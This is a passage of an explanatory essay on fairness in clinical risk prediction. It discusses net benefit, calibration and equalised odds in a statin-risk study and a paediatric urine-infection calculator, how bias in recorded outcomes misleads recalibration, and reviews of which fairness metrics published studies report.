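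Net benefit is more useful for comparing two models in one group than for comparing two groups. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 30% but only 0.10 in a group with a base rate of 10%.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, used this measure to test whether fairness constraints help patients. They predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk from the insurance claims of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by 27.5% and cause everyone the same harm. If the benefit equals the harm at a risk of 7.5%, the harm is equivalent to 27.5% of 7.5%, or about 2.1 percentage points of risk. The woman with a 9% risk would gain 2.5 points from a statin, for a net gain of 0.4 points, but she misses this gain if the model gives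 her a score of 6%.

In their first experiment, the researchers compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, penalising differences between groups in the AUC or training loss, and prioritising the group with the worst results. They defined groups by race, ethnicity and sex, or by conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. No alternative consistently gave every group more net benefit. Some produced small gains at a fixed threshold because they were better calibrated there. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative did better than ordinary training for any group.

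The second experiment penalised violations of equalised odds. A weak penalty improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat. Strong penalties pushed the scores towards the average, so that the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration, and adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the adjustment also undid the fairness constraint, since the groups' error rates then differed about as much as under ordinary training, or more.

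This study comes closer to the counterfactual criteria than the others because the researchers stopped counting a person's outcomes once that person started a statin, and gave more weight to similar people with longer follow-up. If the records contain everything that influences both statin prescriptions and cardiovascular risk, the result approximates the outcomes people would have had without statins. The second experiment therefore came close to testing counterfactual equalised odds with "no statin" as the baseline, although the researchers did not present it that way. The approximation relies heavily on the weights, because follow-up ended for about 82% of people before their ten-year outcome was known.

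Pfohl and colleagues state two main conditions for their conclusion: errors in the recorded outcome must not differ between groups, and the hospital must be free to choose its threshold. The second condition may fail in a clinic with only 50 places, which may have to turn away patients who would benefit. If one group has more high-risk patients than another, the groups may then lose different amounts of benefit even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

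A smaller study also suggests that equalising an error rate may do little for patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to take a urine sample from a young child with a fever. In 2022, its developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier urinary infections. The new version detected infections at more similar rates in Black children and other children.

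Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the resulting decisions, using the financial cost of each possible course of events. Their estimates were 0.9504 for the old version and 0.9499 for the new one, a negligible difference. The revision mostly changed which children were recommended a catheter. Among Black children, it added 27 recommendations and withdrew 7. Among the other children, it added 8 and withdrew 35.

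The difference in average value between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. The researchers describe this change as not statistically significant, but it was about three times its own standard deviation, which would usually count as significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the revision made little difference to patients overall than that it did not make outcomes more equal.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

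The case for calibration depends on the first of the two conditions. Suppose the model correctly gives the woman in the statin example a score of 9%, but doctors diagnose and record only two thirds of the heart attacks and strokes in her group. The records then show a rate of 6% among women like her, so the correct score looks too high. If the hospital recalibrates the model for her group, her score falls to 6%, below the 7.5% threshold.

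The new score would pass any calibration check based on those records. Net benefit would not reveal the problem either, because treating women like her would appear from the records to do more harm than good. She gets the same score as in the earlier example and misses the same treatment, but this time recalibration caused the error.

An American model used healthcare costs to represent health needs. According to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, the resulting bias reduced the number of Black patients eligible for extra care by more than half. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that correcting the measure of need substantially increased the proportion of Black patients the model selected.

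Equalised odds is not a reliable remedy, because it uses the same flawed outcome. Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding an outcome measure that is equally accurate in every group and checking calibration against it. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, but it helps only if the groups' true risks are equal. Hospitals cannot tell this from the records alone, since a recorded rate of 6% could reflect either lower risk or missed diagnoses. They would need other evidence, such as a study that examined members of every group equally thoroughly.

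Replacing Y with Y⁰ corrects the distortion from treatment that prevents the outcome, but not from doctors failing to record it. If untreated patients in one group deteriorate without anyone noticing, an auditor will underestimate their untreated risk as well. Counterfactual fairness does not solve this problem either, because developers still train the model on recorded outcomes, as in the earlier example of missing diagnosis codes.

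### What clinical studies measure

Published fairness measures for clinical models mostly concern error rates and other aspects of accuracy. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* covers 63 measures, 48 of which compare a model's performance between groups. Five of these concern calibration and only one, subgroup net benefit, concerns clinical usefulness. Researchers developed only 19 of the 63 specifically for healthcare.

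The reviewers consider equal calibration desirable in principle, but want researchers to show a calibration plot for each group, because summary figures can depend on how the scores are divided into bands and can treat overestimates and underestimates as equivalent. They think subgroup net benefit could be particularly relevant, though it needs more testing. They also suggest that developers aim for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of insisting on equality.

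The reviewers left out counterfactual criteria, so these counts do not show how often researchers use them. In the preprint, Matos and colleagues note that later papers often call counterfactual fairness a metric, but say it did not meet their own definition of one.

In a second review, *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 45 high-impact papers on risk models, 23 about cardiovascular disease and 22 about COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, counterfactual or otherwise. The search was from November 2023 and covered only two diseases, so practice may have changed since or may differ for other diseases.

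They also found that in 92% of the cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the participants belonged to a single group. The same is true of the populations of many countries, but it can leave the smaller groups with too few patients for a reliable calibration curve, as happened with the Black men in the statin experiment.
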